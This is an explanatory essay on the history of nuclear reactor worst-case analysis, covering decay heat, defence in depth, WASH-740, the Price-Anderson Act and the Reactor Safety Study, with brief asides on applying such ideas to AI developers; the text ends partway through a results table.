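# Safety culture, defence in depth and worst-case analysis in nuclear power and other high-hazard industries

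## What reactor accidents are and what stating a worst case involves

Nuclear safety is the branch of engineering and regulation that tries to prevent reactor accidents and to limit the harm from those that happen. One of its methods, worst-case analysis, describes in advance the most serious accident that an operator considers. Defence in depth means layering protections so that if one fails, a later one still works. Safety culture, a phrase that came into use after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, refers to the habits and attitudes that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety. Chemical, oil and aerospace companies have adopted their own versions of these ideas, and since 2023 people have asked whether the companies that build the most capable AI models should do the same.

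Nuclear power was the first civil industry that had to state in advance how bad its worst accident could be. Judging its answers requires knowing where the danger in a reactor comes from. Most of it comes from the radioactive material that the chain reaction leaves behind.

### Fission and the heat that remains

A nuclear power plant makes electricity from the heat released by splitting uranium atoms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, explains the process in a training manual, *The Fission Process and Heat Production*. An atom of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron and becomes uranium-236, which is highly unstable. About 80 per cent of these atoms then split, or fission, into smaller atoms, each giving off heat and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons can split further atoms, starting a chain reaction. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235,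 so fuel makers raise the share to between 3.5 and 5 per cent for most American power reactors. At that concentration the fuel cannot explode like a nuclear weapon.

In the most common reactor designs, ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel and slows neutrons, which makes uranium-235 more likely to absorb them. If the water gets hotter, it becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons, so the power tends to fall. Operators adjust the power with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Inserting all the rods at once, which engineers call a scram, takes two to four seconds and stops the chain reaction.

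Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a scram. Fission leaves behind smaller atoms, called fission products, which are mostly very radioactive. The control rods cannot stop them from decaying, and the energy from each decay ends up as heat in and around the fuel, known as decay heat. In *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat*, Yoshida adds a further source, the heavy elements that build up when uranium absorbs neutrons without splitting. Yoshida treats the struggle with decay heat as the central problem at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant where three reactors melted down in 2011.

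An old approximation, usually credited to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, gives the size of the problem:

P/P₀ = 0.066 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The first term in the brackets falls quickly and then very slowly, because the short-lived atoms decay early and the long-lived ones remain. The second term corrects for the length of the run, since a reactor that has run only briefly has built up few long-lived products.

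Take a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts (MW), which is enough to make roughly 1,000 MW of electricity, and suppose it has run for a year. T is then about 31.5 million seconds. An hour after shutdown t is 3,600, so the first term is 0.194 and the other is 0.032. The difference is about 0.163. Multiplying by 0.066 gives 0.0107, or just over 1 per cent of full power, which is 32 MW. The same sum for other times gives:

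| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 14 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 7.6 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4.2 MW |

Had the reactor run for only a day, the figure after an hour would be 18 MW instead of 32.

The formula is approximate and works from about ten seconds to a hundred days after shutdown. Some textbook figures for the first hour are nearer 1.5 per cent of full power, or 45 MW, but the difference hardly matters here. At atmospheric pressure, 32 MW boils away about 14 kilograms of water every second, or some 50 tonnes an hour. Operators cannot switch this heat off, so they have to keep replacing the water or removing the heat, and must continue for years after the fuel has been moved to a storage pool.

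### The barriers, and what happens when cooling stops

Fission products inside the fuel do the public no harm, so reactor designers put physical barriers around them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes safety standards for the industry, has an advisory group that lists four in the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999):

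- the fuel itself, a ceramic that traps most fission products within its own structure;
- the cladding, a sealed metal tube (usually of zirconium alloy) around each stack of fuel pellets;
- the coolant boundary, meaning the steel reactor vessel and the pipes through which its water circulates;
- the containment, the strong, nearly leak-tight structure around the vessel and pipes.

Heat threatens all four barriers, and decay heat comes from the material they are meant to contain. According to the NRC, cladding normally runs at about 340 °C and the water around it at about 315 °C. Temperatures above roughly 980 °C can damage the cladding, sustained temperatures above 1,200 °C significantly damage the fuel, and the ceramic melts at around 2,900 °C.

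Suppose that an hour after a scram the pumps stop and nobody can restart them. The water left in the vessel boils, and steam escapes through the relief valves. The water level drops until the top of the fuel is surrounded by steam, which cools it far less well than water. A core of this size holds about 100 tonnes of fuel. If none of the 32 MW could escape, the fuel would warm by about one degree per second and go from the temperature of the water to 1,200 °C in about 15 minutes. Real fuel takes longer because it loses some heat to the steam.

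The hot zirconium cladding then reacts with steam, producing zirconium oxide, hydrogen and more heat (Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂). The reaction speeds up as the metal gets hotter, so past a certain point the cladding helps to heat itself. The reaction also makes the cladding brittle. The hydrogen can burn or explode if it mixes with air.

As the cladding fails, it reacts with the fuel inside it, and parts of the core start to slump before the ceramic fuel has reached its melting point. The rods, which stood in rows with water channels between them, collapse into a heap that is much harder to cool, so restarting the pumps at this stage may be too late. If it is, the debris can melt through the bottom of the reactor vessel. The containment is then the only barrier left, and it has to withstand steam, hydrogen and molten fuel at the same time. All this can take hours or days, depending on the type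 of reactor and how much water it started with.

One failure, the loss of cooling, has by then got through three of the four barriers in turn.

### Accidents inside and beyond the design basis

Designers cannot plan for every accident, so they and regulators choose a set that the plant must withstand without a dangerous release. These are called design-basis accidents. In its safety glossary, the IAEA also asks for conservative methods, which means that analysts deliberately make unfavourable assumptions. *Accidents and Transients*, a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives typical examples of design-basis accidents: the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel breaks, a control rod shoots out of the core, or the largest pump circulating the water seizes up. Each begins with a single event, as design-basis accidents generally do.

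An accident worse than those a plant is designed to withstand is called a beyond-design-basis accident. Many of these involve several failures at once. In its glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents*, the NRC says that such sequences are possible but that designers did not fully consider them because they seemed too unlikely. The limit of the design basis therefore reflects a judgement about probability rather than about what is physically possible.

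A beyond-design-basis accident is one worse than the plant's designers planned for. Such an accident can leave the core intact, and it is called a severe accident only if it badly damages or melts the fuel.

Core damage frequency is the expected number of fuel-damaging accidents per reactor per year. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the NRC, defines these as accidents that uncover and heat the core until analysts expect severe fuel damage, in enough of the core to affect public health if the radioactive material got out. The frequency includes these accidents whether or not the containment holds. The NRC has a separate measure, the large early release frequency, for releases that get out before people nearby can take shelter or leave.

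The IAEA advisory group set a target of fewer than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation for existing plants, and fewer than one per 100,000 years for future plants. These targets apply to a single reactor. If 400 reactors all just met the target for existing plants, the world could expect one case of severe core damage every 25 years on average.

Defence in depth covers more than the four barriers. The same advisory group describes five levels of protection, from sound construction to emergency response outside the site. The aim is that no single mechanical or human failure hurts the public, and that even unlikely combinations of failures do little harm.

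### Four questions to ask of a worst case

A stated worst case is an operator's written account of the worst accident it considers. Such accounts vary enormously, from a paragraph to thousands of pages, and it helps to put the same questions to all of them:

- What sequence of events does the operator assume?
- How much harm follows?
- How likely is it?
- What physical or other limit stops it being worse?

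All but the last have a long history in the nuclear industry. In 1981, the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed defining risk as the combined answer to what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. Siu and colleagues report that the NRC has used this definition ever since.

An older practice is to define risk as probability multiplied by harm. The IAEA advisory group uses this definition but concedes that keeping the two separate is usually more useful, because both can be very uncertain. Anyone given only the product also cannot tell an accident that kills one person every year from one that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years. Both average one death a year, but emergency planners, insurers and neighbours would treat them differently.

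Kaplan and Garrick's questions apply to any accident on a list. The question about limits is needed because calling one accident the worst also implies that no accident missing from the list is worse. An operator could describe a sequence in perfect detail, with sound figures for harm and likelihood, without giving any reason to think that nothing worse can happen.

The questions can all be answered for the broken pipe. In the assumed sequence, the largest pipe breaks, water rushes out, the control rods stop the chain reaction, and emergency pumps refill the vessel before the cladding gets too hot. The harm is some damaged fuel and a radioactive release within the legal limits. Nobody expects the accident to happen during the life of the plant. The upper limit on the accident's size also looks firm, because the plant has no larger pipe.

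That limit applies only to the size of the hole, though. If the emergency pumps fail, the same broken pipe ends in a melted core. The limit also doesn't cover a split in the reactor vessel itself, which would make a bigger hole than any broken pipe. Designers leave that case out on grounds of likelihood, which is reasonable because good steel and regular inspection make it very unlikely.

The harm stated in a worst case also depends on which effects the operator counts. The IAEA advisory group's definition of radiological hazard includes effects on the health of workers and the public and contamination of land, air, water and food. A worst case that includes only early deaths from radiation can seem much less severe than one that also includes later cancers and abandoned farmland, even when both describe the same release.

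The amount of radioactive material present sets a firmer limit, because an accident cannot release more than the core and any used fuel stored nearby contain. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Course (R-800)* describes the material in the core as the actual hazard, which no argument about safety can change. This upper bound is very high. Anyone who wants a lower figure has to argue that something will keep part of the material in, such as the ceramic fuel, the containment, or operators who restore cooling in time. Much of the dispute over reactor worst cases has been about whether such arguments are credible.

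A stated limit on what can happen in an accident sometimes rests partly on a probability. The IAEA uses the term "practical elimination" for accident sequences that a designer has either made physically impossible or shown with high confidence to be extremely unlikely. Only physical impossibility sets a limit, because showing that a sequence is extremely unlikely depends on the same estimates as any other claim about likelihood. The agency's own glossary editors warn that "practically eliminated" is misleading and recommend plain language instead.

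## The first worst-case studies, 1942–1966

People designing the atomic bomb were the first to analyse a nuclear worst case. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American wartime programme that became the Manhattan Project, worried that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start nuclear fusion in the air, joining light atoms together and releasing energy. If the nitrogen in one region of air released enough energy to start fusion in the next, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division.

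### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the first bombs. They compared the energy that nitrogen fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, because the reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Electrons in very hot air radiate when they pass close to nuclei, and most of this radiation escapes without heating the air nearby because air is transparent to it.

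Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for instance, that fast nuclei reacted whenever they touched, and that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic plausible reaction. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter and fell to about 1.6 just above 100 billion degrees.

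The margin was wider than a factor of 1.6, because that factor applies to a temperature that no bomb of the time could have produced in a large enough volume of air. The physicists calculated that heating such a volume, a ball more than 50 metres in radius, would take the complete fission of some 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki fissioned about one kilogram. In a ball of air that large, escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off more of their energy, widening the margin further. But the physicists allowed that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted more work done because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

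They answered with a physical limit and gave no probability. The number people now associate with the episode came later, from an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. By Buck's account, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than about three in a million, and calculations had put it slightly lower.

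Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced the figure of three in a million. Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe thought that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, which would have been easy to do, and Kent infers that Compton did say it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also quotes Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, that remark rules out even a three-in-a-million risk.

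Compton probably gave the number without anyone having calculated it. There is no good evidence that the project set this limit beforehand and then met it. Some writers on AI nevertheless treat the limit as fact, for example in "We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated", part of *If Anyone Builds It*. A proposed measure of AI risk, the "Compton constant", is named after the story.

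### Keeping people at a distance

Reactors had no equivalent of the radiation losses that protect the atmosphere. After the war the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the weapons programme, and it later also promoted and regulated civil nuclear power. Teller chaired its Reactor Safeguard Committee, which worried about the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made plutonium for bombs. Wellock found in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) that the committee was already asking for a probability in 1950, and would have been reassured if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was one in a million. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to estimate the odds but had too little operating experience and computing power.

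Without a probability, the committee relied on distance. Its 1950 rule set the radius of the area around a reactor where nobody could live:

R = 0.01 √P

R is the distance in miles and P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. Because R grows with the square root of P, the area to be kept empty grows in proportion to the power. A 500 MW reactor would need about 7 miles on every side, and a 3,000 MW reactor would need 17 miles, which is some 940 square miles of land.

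The government could find that much land in the desert, but electricity companies could not find it near their customers, where they wanted to build. Reactor designers offered them a containment building as a substitute for distance. This made civil nuclear power practical, but a containment building, unlike distance, can break.

### How the insurers saw it

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, but the companies soon found they could not buy enough insurance. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) recounts what followed, using government files. Francis McCune of General Electric warned Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that damage from a major accident could exceed the entire assets of any contractor or insurer. The AEC then gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study its records. In June 1955 they reported that a catastrophe was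 unlikely but could be more serious than anything known in industry.

By May 1956 insurers had formed three pools that together offered $60–65 million per plant. No other American industry had ever been able to get more than $15 million, but electricity companies still wanted more. Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison in New York, had first told Congress that the lack of insurance would not delay the company's reactor. A year later he said the company would build the reactor but would not put fuel in it until someone solved the problem.

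The AEC asked Congress for unlimited government cover above what the insurers would provide, because it saw no sound basis for any particular ceiling. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive who chaired the Joint Committee, doubted that Congress would approve unlimited cover. The committee chose $500 million, which its staff director, James Ramey, had suggested because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

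The damage estimates changed while the committee was considering the bill. In May 1956 the AEC commissioner Willard Libby estimated property damage of $50–200 million in a "worst possible case", in which a reactor of 100 MW thermal lost all its fission products. Anderson asked why the AEC needed unlimited cover if the damage would be no higher than that. But companies were planning much larger reactors than Libby's. In June the AEC sent the committee new figures, which ran up to $900 million for a plant generating 200 MW of electricity. Consolidated Edison's planned plant would generate 265 MW. The committee kept its figure of $500 million.

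During the hearings, Senator Henry Jackson pointed out that a small chance of an accident did not mean that the damage would be small. Representative Chet Holifield opposed the bill. He argued that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover the full risk, Congress should not gamble with the lives of people in cities, and the government should build the first reactors itself at isolated sites. The bill stalled that summer in a separate fight over government-built reactors.

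### WASH-740

The Joint Committee wanted a fuller study before it tried again, and the AEC gave the job to Brookhaven National Laboratory. The AEC published the study in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its report number, WASH-740. It covers a power reactor of 500 MW thermal, which would generate 100 to 200 MW of electricity. The Brookhaven team placed this imaginary reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter.

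The team spent little effort on how the accident would start and worked mostly on what would follow. In the worst sequence, as Wellock summarises it, the reactor suddenly loses its cooling water, and the emergency cooling and containment both fail. In one case the containment held, in another the volatile fission products escaped, and in the most severe case half of all the fission products escaped.

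For each release the team varied the weather, the temperature of the radioactive cloud and the size of the particles in it. A night-time temperature inversion, in which warmer air sits above cooler air, can keep a cloud close to the ground where people breathe it. Rain washes material out of the cloud, so land near the reactor gets more of it and places farther away get less. The results covered a very wide range:

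| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 3,400 |
| Injuries | 0 | 43,000 |
| Property damage | $0.5 million | $7 billion |

In the worst conditions, the cloud could kill people up to 15 miles away and injure them up to about 45 miles away. It could contaminate as much as 150,000 square miles, roughly the area of Montana. Contaminated land accounted for most of the $7 billion.

Estimating casualties from a cloud also required assumptions about how a given exposure would affect people. *Exposure Criteria for Estimating the Consequences of a Catastrophe* considered two similar releases and measured exposure as the concentration in the air multiplied by the time a person spends in it. For the larger release, it treated exposures above 400 curie-seconds per cubic metre as probably fatal and those below 10 as not expected to cause illness.

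The study was much weaker on likelihood. The AEC polled experts and described the probability as "exceedingly low", which Wellock puts at around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of this probability. No full-scale civil power reactor was yet operating in the United States, so the experts had almost nothing to rely on except their engineering judgement.

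The study also did not set a firm upper limit on harm. The $7 billion was the top of the range for a release of only half the fission products from a 500 MW reactor at one imaginary site. A larger reactor would contain more fission products, and within ten years companies were ordering reactors about six times as powerful.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. After an accident, the government would pay up to $500 million on top of the $60 million available from insurers, and the plant's owners and builders would owe nothing more. Congress could vote additional money but did not have to. Without it, victims of an accident with WASH-740's highest damage figure would have received 8 cents for every dollar they lost.

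The study still helped the bill. Private insurers plainly could not cover damage on that scale, and because the AEC had assured Congress that such an accident was very unlikely, Congress could accept the liability without expecting to pay. In its report to Congress that July, the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) mentioned the study in the same paragraph as the insurance pools and its support for government cover. But the estimate had no visible effect on the ceiling, which stayed where Ramey had put it.

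The limit that insurers set on their cover is good evidence that the possible losses were huge and the odds unknown. It doesn't quite show that they thought reactors were dangerous, though critics have often taken the Act as proof of this. The insurers offered four times as much cover as any other industry had ever had, and said that the chance of a catastrophe was remote. An insurer will limit its stake in any event that could bankrupt it, even a very unlikely one, and will be more careful still when it has no accident records from which to set a price.

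The electricity companies' behaviour is harder to explain away. Their executives told Congress, perhaps sincerely, that a catastrophe was extremely improbable, yet several would not build or fuel a reactor while their own companies might have to pay for the damage.

### The maximum credible accident

Regulators could not use WASH-740's worst case to approve sites, because hardly any site near a city would have passed. They used a milder one, the maximum credible accident, which was the worst they thought believable. WASH-740's most severe case was well beyond that, because in it the containment failed. The two are easy to confuse, and Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, for example, describes the 1957 study as an estimate of a maximum credible accident.

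For a water-cooled reactor, the maximum credible accident usually began with a break in the largest cooling pipe. The AEC built this approach into its 1962 siting regulation. Applicants had to assume that much of the core melted and released its fission products into the containment building. They then calculated how much would leak out and what dose people would receive at various distances.

The regulation defined two zones. The plant's owner controlled the inner zone, and a person at its edge could receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid in the first two hours. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 25 rem is too little to cause radiation sickness.) The same limits applied at the edge of the outer zone, where few people could live, for as long as the cloud took to pass. The nearest town of about 25,000 people had to be at least a third farther from the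 reactor than the outer zone's edge.

In this accident the pipe failed and the cooling failed badly enough to melt fuel, but the containment held. The AEC's accompanying guidance shows how much depended on the containment. It assumed that half the core's iodine would enter the building and half of that would stick to surfaces, leaving a quarter in the air. If the building leaked 0.1 per cent of its air per day, about 0.002 per cent of the core's iodine would escape in two hours. In WASH-740's most severe case, half the core's iodine escaped, 24,000 times as much.

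The regulation was strict about many things inside the building and required applicants to assume a very serious accident, but it did not explain why the building would stay intact if the core melted. Regulators took that for granted. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled the thinking in a passage that Wellock quotes: "The consequence of even the worst accident was zero." That position became untenable in 1966, when reviewers of two large reactors realised that a molten core might breach the containment.

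### The update that stayed in a drawer

By then the AEC had already re-examined WASH-740. Opponents of nuclear power constantly quoted the 1957 figures, and Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC in the 1970s, called the report an "albatross around our necks". In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, a request that Wellock calls a major mistake.

Brookhaven's new figures were worse because, according to Wellock, reactors had grown and held more fission products. The Environment & Society Portal gives the totals as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. Estimated deaths had risen 13-fold, while estimated damage had little more than doubled. Deaths can rise faster than the amount released because a stronger cloud remains lethal farther from the plant and may reach places where many more people live.

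The AEC tried to put these numbers in context by estimating the probability of a major accident. Its contractor, the Planning Research Corporation, concluded from the limited operating record that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation. This was only an upper bound, and it mostly reflected how short the record was. As a rough rule, if reactors have run for N years in total without a major accident, the chance of one per year of operation is probably below 3/N, so even 1,500 years without an accident would support only the same bound of one in 500. With 1,000 reactors running, that bound would still allow two major accidents a year.

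A second estimate combined failure data with expert judgement and put the odds of an accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. Wellock remarks that even at the pessimistic end, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The results of the two methods differed by a factor of at least 200,000. The AEC's regulatory staff decided the estimates were useless.

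The AEC did not publish the update. In 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee by letter that a major accident now looked even less likely but that the damage could be greater than the 1957 study had suggested. The letter did not include Brookhaven's new casualty figures. The AEC later refused requests for the study from opponents of nuclear power and from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, but promised Gravel a new study instead. It released the papers in 1973, after the Union of Concerned Scientists filed an information request.

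Nuclear Monitor calls this a cover-up, while Wellock writes that the update was unpublished but "not secret". Seaborg's letter partly supports Wellock, since Congress did learn whether the figures had gone up or down, but people living near the planned reactors did not learn the figures themselves. The AEC's trouble with probabilities doesn't fully explain why it didn't publish them, because it had published WASH-740 in 1957 without a firm probability either.

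## Core melt and the turn to probabilities, 1966–1979

The reviewers who lost confidence in the containment in 1966 belonged to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who commented on every application to build a power reactor. They were considering a third reactor at Dresden, near Chicago, and a second at Indian Point, north of New York City. Both had looked like easy cases because Dresden III was a copy of a reactor the AEC had already approved and Indian Point already had a reactor running.

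### How a molten core could breach the containment

Walker (1992) explains in *Containing the Atom* that the problem was reactor size. Indian Point II would generate 916 MW of electricity, about three times as much as the neighbouring reactor. A larger core gives off more decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. If the emergency cooling failed, the fuel might melt through the reactor vessel and then through the concrete floor of the containment. Engineers called this the China syndrome because the fuel would be heading down through the earth, as if towards China. The fuel might also hit water and cause a steam explosion, or release gases that exploded.

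The AEC's siting rules had treated the core and the containment as separate barriers. Suppose a core melts once in 1,000 years of operation, and a containment fails once in 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are unrelated, both happen together once in a million years. If a molten core always breaks the containment, both happen once in 1,000 years, and the containment only gives people more time before a release. The second case is a form of common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards.

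The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had raised a similar worry a year earlier in *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), a letter to the AEC's chairman. Containment designers generally assumed that a sudden, large rupture of the steel reactor vessel was "incredible". The committee agreed that it was very unlikely, but wanted future designs to make some provision for it. Manufacturers were annoyed. According to Walker, one industry representative complained that companies always had to prove things while the committee could "just think, opine", and a company that made the vessels put the possibility of a massive failure at zero.

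Nobody had a proven way to stop a molten core. Westinghouse offered to put a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel at Indian Point II but did not rely on it. Like General Electric, it relied on more emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. The committee accepted this for the two reactors. It also drafted a letter asking for designs that could withstand a core melt even if the emergency cooling failed, and for those designs to be highly developed within two years.

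The AEC's commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter because they feared that the public would misunderstand it and that it would hurt the industry. They offered to set up a task force instead. The committee gave way, although some members protested that they had approved the reactors on the understanding that the letter would be sent.

A month later, in October 1966, two fuel assemblies partly melted in the small Fermi reactor in Michigan, which used liquid sodium as its coolant. Two loose pieces of zirconium had blocked the coolant flow. The builders had installed them as a safety measure, to disperse molten fuel in an accident, but left them off the construction drawings. The damage stayed inside the plant. The accident revealed little about Dresden or Indian Point, whose designs were very different, but it was an early example of a safety feature causing the kind of accident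 it was meant to control.

### The Ergen report and the cooling hearings

William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, chaired the task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. Their 1967 report was reassuring about the chance of a meltdown and the design of emergency cooling systems. But the task force accepted that if the cooling failed, a molten core could breach the containment. It recommended working mainly on better cooling, because too little was known about molten cores to design a reliable way of catching one.

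The containment now depended on the pumps and pipes that were supposed to cool the core in an emergency, and nobody had tested those systems under realistic conditions. Since the early 1960s, the AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho called LOFT ("loss of fluid test"). Researchers would break a large pipe, cut off the cooling and let the core melt. The AEC first hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965, but by that year it expected the meltdown test no earlier than 1969. When LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, its purpose had changed from melting a core to testing the emergency cooling.

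In smaller experiments in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam pressure in an electrically heated model of a reactor drove the emergency water out through the broken pipe before it could reach the core. The AEC argued that such a small model showed little about a full-sized reactor. It issued interim rules for emergency cooling in June 1971 and, after objections, opened a public hearing on them in January 1972.

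*Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the hearing's participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen electricity companies and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall, both of the Union of Concerned Scientists, led the coalition's technical case. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees.

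Most of the argument was about computer models. Without a full-scale test, manufacturers had to calculate whether the water would arrive before the cladding got too hot, and several scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they did not trust the calculations. The hearing lasted until July 1973 and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript. That December the AEC lowered the limit on calculated peak cladding temperature from 2,300 °F to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) and restricted how much of the cladding could oxidize.

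These rules were stricter, but operators still had to show by calculation that they met them. Physics Today reported that a group of physicists who studied reactor safety in 1975 recommended a "greatly expanded" research programme. In the later LOFT experiments, the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. The critics had been right that the evidence was thin, but the cooling worked better than they had feared.

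### Class 9 accidents and Farmer's objection

Meanwhile the AEC had to decide what to tell the public about core melt. A 1969 law required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects, and in 1971 a court ruled that the AEC had not been doing this properly for reactors. That December the AEC proposed sorting accidents into nine classes. Class 1 covered trivial incidents, Class 8 covered the design-basis accidents, and Class 9 covered everything worse.

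Applicants did not have to discuss Class 9 accidents in their environmental reports. The AEC accepted that the consequences could be severe, but maintained that good design, multiple barriers and careful operation made such accidents so unlikely that the risk was extremely small. It had no calculation to support this, because its attempts to produce one in the 1960s had failed.

F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, had already attacked this way of thinking in a paper for an IAEA symposium in Vienna in 1967. He saw no logical way to divide accidents into credible ones, which designers must guard against completely, and incredible ones, which they may ignore. Likelihood varies continuously, so an accident that only just counts as incredible is hardly less likely than one that only just counts as credible, and it may do much more harm.

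Farmer proposed a graph instead. The horizontal axis showed how much radioactive iodine an accident would release, and the vertical axis showed how often it would happen. A line separated tolerable accidents from intolerable ones. It fell steeply, so an accident releasing ten times as much iodine had to be about thirty times as rare to be tolerable. Even very unlikely accidents belonged on the graph, and calling one incredible was not enough to make it acceptable.

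Farmer's graph was used to judge each accident separately, so a hundred different accidents could each fall just below the line even though their combined risk was well above it. An analyst could also make a plant look safer by splitting one accident into ten variants. Avoiding these problems required adding up the risks from all the ways a reactor could fail, which nobody had yet done for a complete plant.

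### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

The AEC began that job in the summer of 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people on a budget of some $4 million. James Ramey, who had suggested the $500 million insurance ceiling, was by then an AEC commissioner. *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review of Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, quotes him as saying in 1973 that he would oppose publishing the study if it showed the loss of even one life.

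The team issued a draft in August 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work the following January and published the final version as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. It covers the two main American designs: the pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water from boiling, and the boiling-water reactor.

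Rasmussen's team started with event trees. An event tree begins with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. In a simplified example, four things matter after the pipe breaks: electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactive material from the air inside the building, and the containment. Each can work or fail, which gives 16 possible sequences. But without electricity none of the other equipment works, so the analyst can cut the tree to seven sequences.

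Each branch needs a probability, and most of these came from fault trees. The analyst starts with a failure, such as the loss of electric power to the safety systems, and works backwards to its possible causes. The systems need both alternating current to run the machinery and direct current to control it, so losing either counts as a loss of power. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about 2 in 1,000. Alternating current fails only if both the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators fail, so the analyst multiplies those two probabilities. The analyst continues down the tree to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors for which records exist.

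Those records were often poor. A few hundred years of reactor operation had produced too few failures, so the team borrowed data from coal-fired power stations and chemical plants. The uncertainty range for most failure rates spanned a factor of 10 to 100, and for a few it spanned a factor of 1,000. The team used a computer to draw random values from these ranges repeatedly and see how much the results varied.

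One of the study's sequences for a pressurised-water reactor shows how the numbers combine. It begins when the plant loses grid power. The reactor shuts down, and the auxiliary feedwater system must supply water to remove the decay heat.

| What happens | Chance | Running total per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The grid supply fails | 0.2 per year | 0.2 |
| Auxiliary feedwater fails too | 0.00015 | 30 in a million |
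| Grid power does not return within about an hour, and the core melts | 0.2 | 6 in a million |
| Power returns too late to run the containment's safety systems | 0.5 | 3 in a million |
| Pressure bursts the containment | 0.6 | about 2 in a million |

The second row shows why dependence between failures matters. When the grid is working, auxiliary feedwater fails only about 4 times in 100,000. Using that figure would give a core melt frequency nearly four times too low. Without the grid, the system's electric pumps need the diesel generators, and two reactors on the site shared one of them.

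The team identified about 1,000 sequences that ended in a melted core. Calculating a separate release for each would have taken too long, so the team grouped the results into release categories, nine for pressurised-water reactors and five for boiling-water reactors. In category 1, a steam explosion breaks the vessel and throws debris through the containment roof. In category 7, the fuel melts down through the floor and the soil traps most of the radioactive material. In categories 8 and 9, the core does not melt.

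Finally, a consequence model estimated the harm each release would do to people and property. It tracked 54 radioactive substances through 90 samples of real weather, using census figures for 68 existing or planned reactor sites. It assumed that people within about 25 miles downwind would leave, at speeds based on past American evacuations. It estimated that a dose of 510 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) would kill half of those who received it. Multiplying the probabilities of the release, the weather and the exposed population gave a probability for each of 140,000 combinations.

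### What the study found

| Outcome | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| The core melts | 1 in 20,000 |
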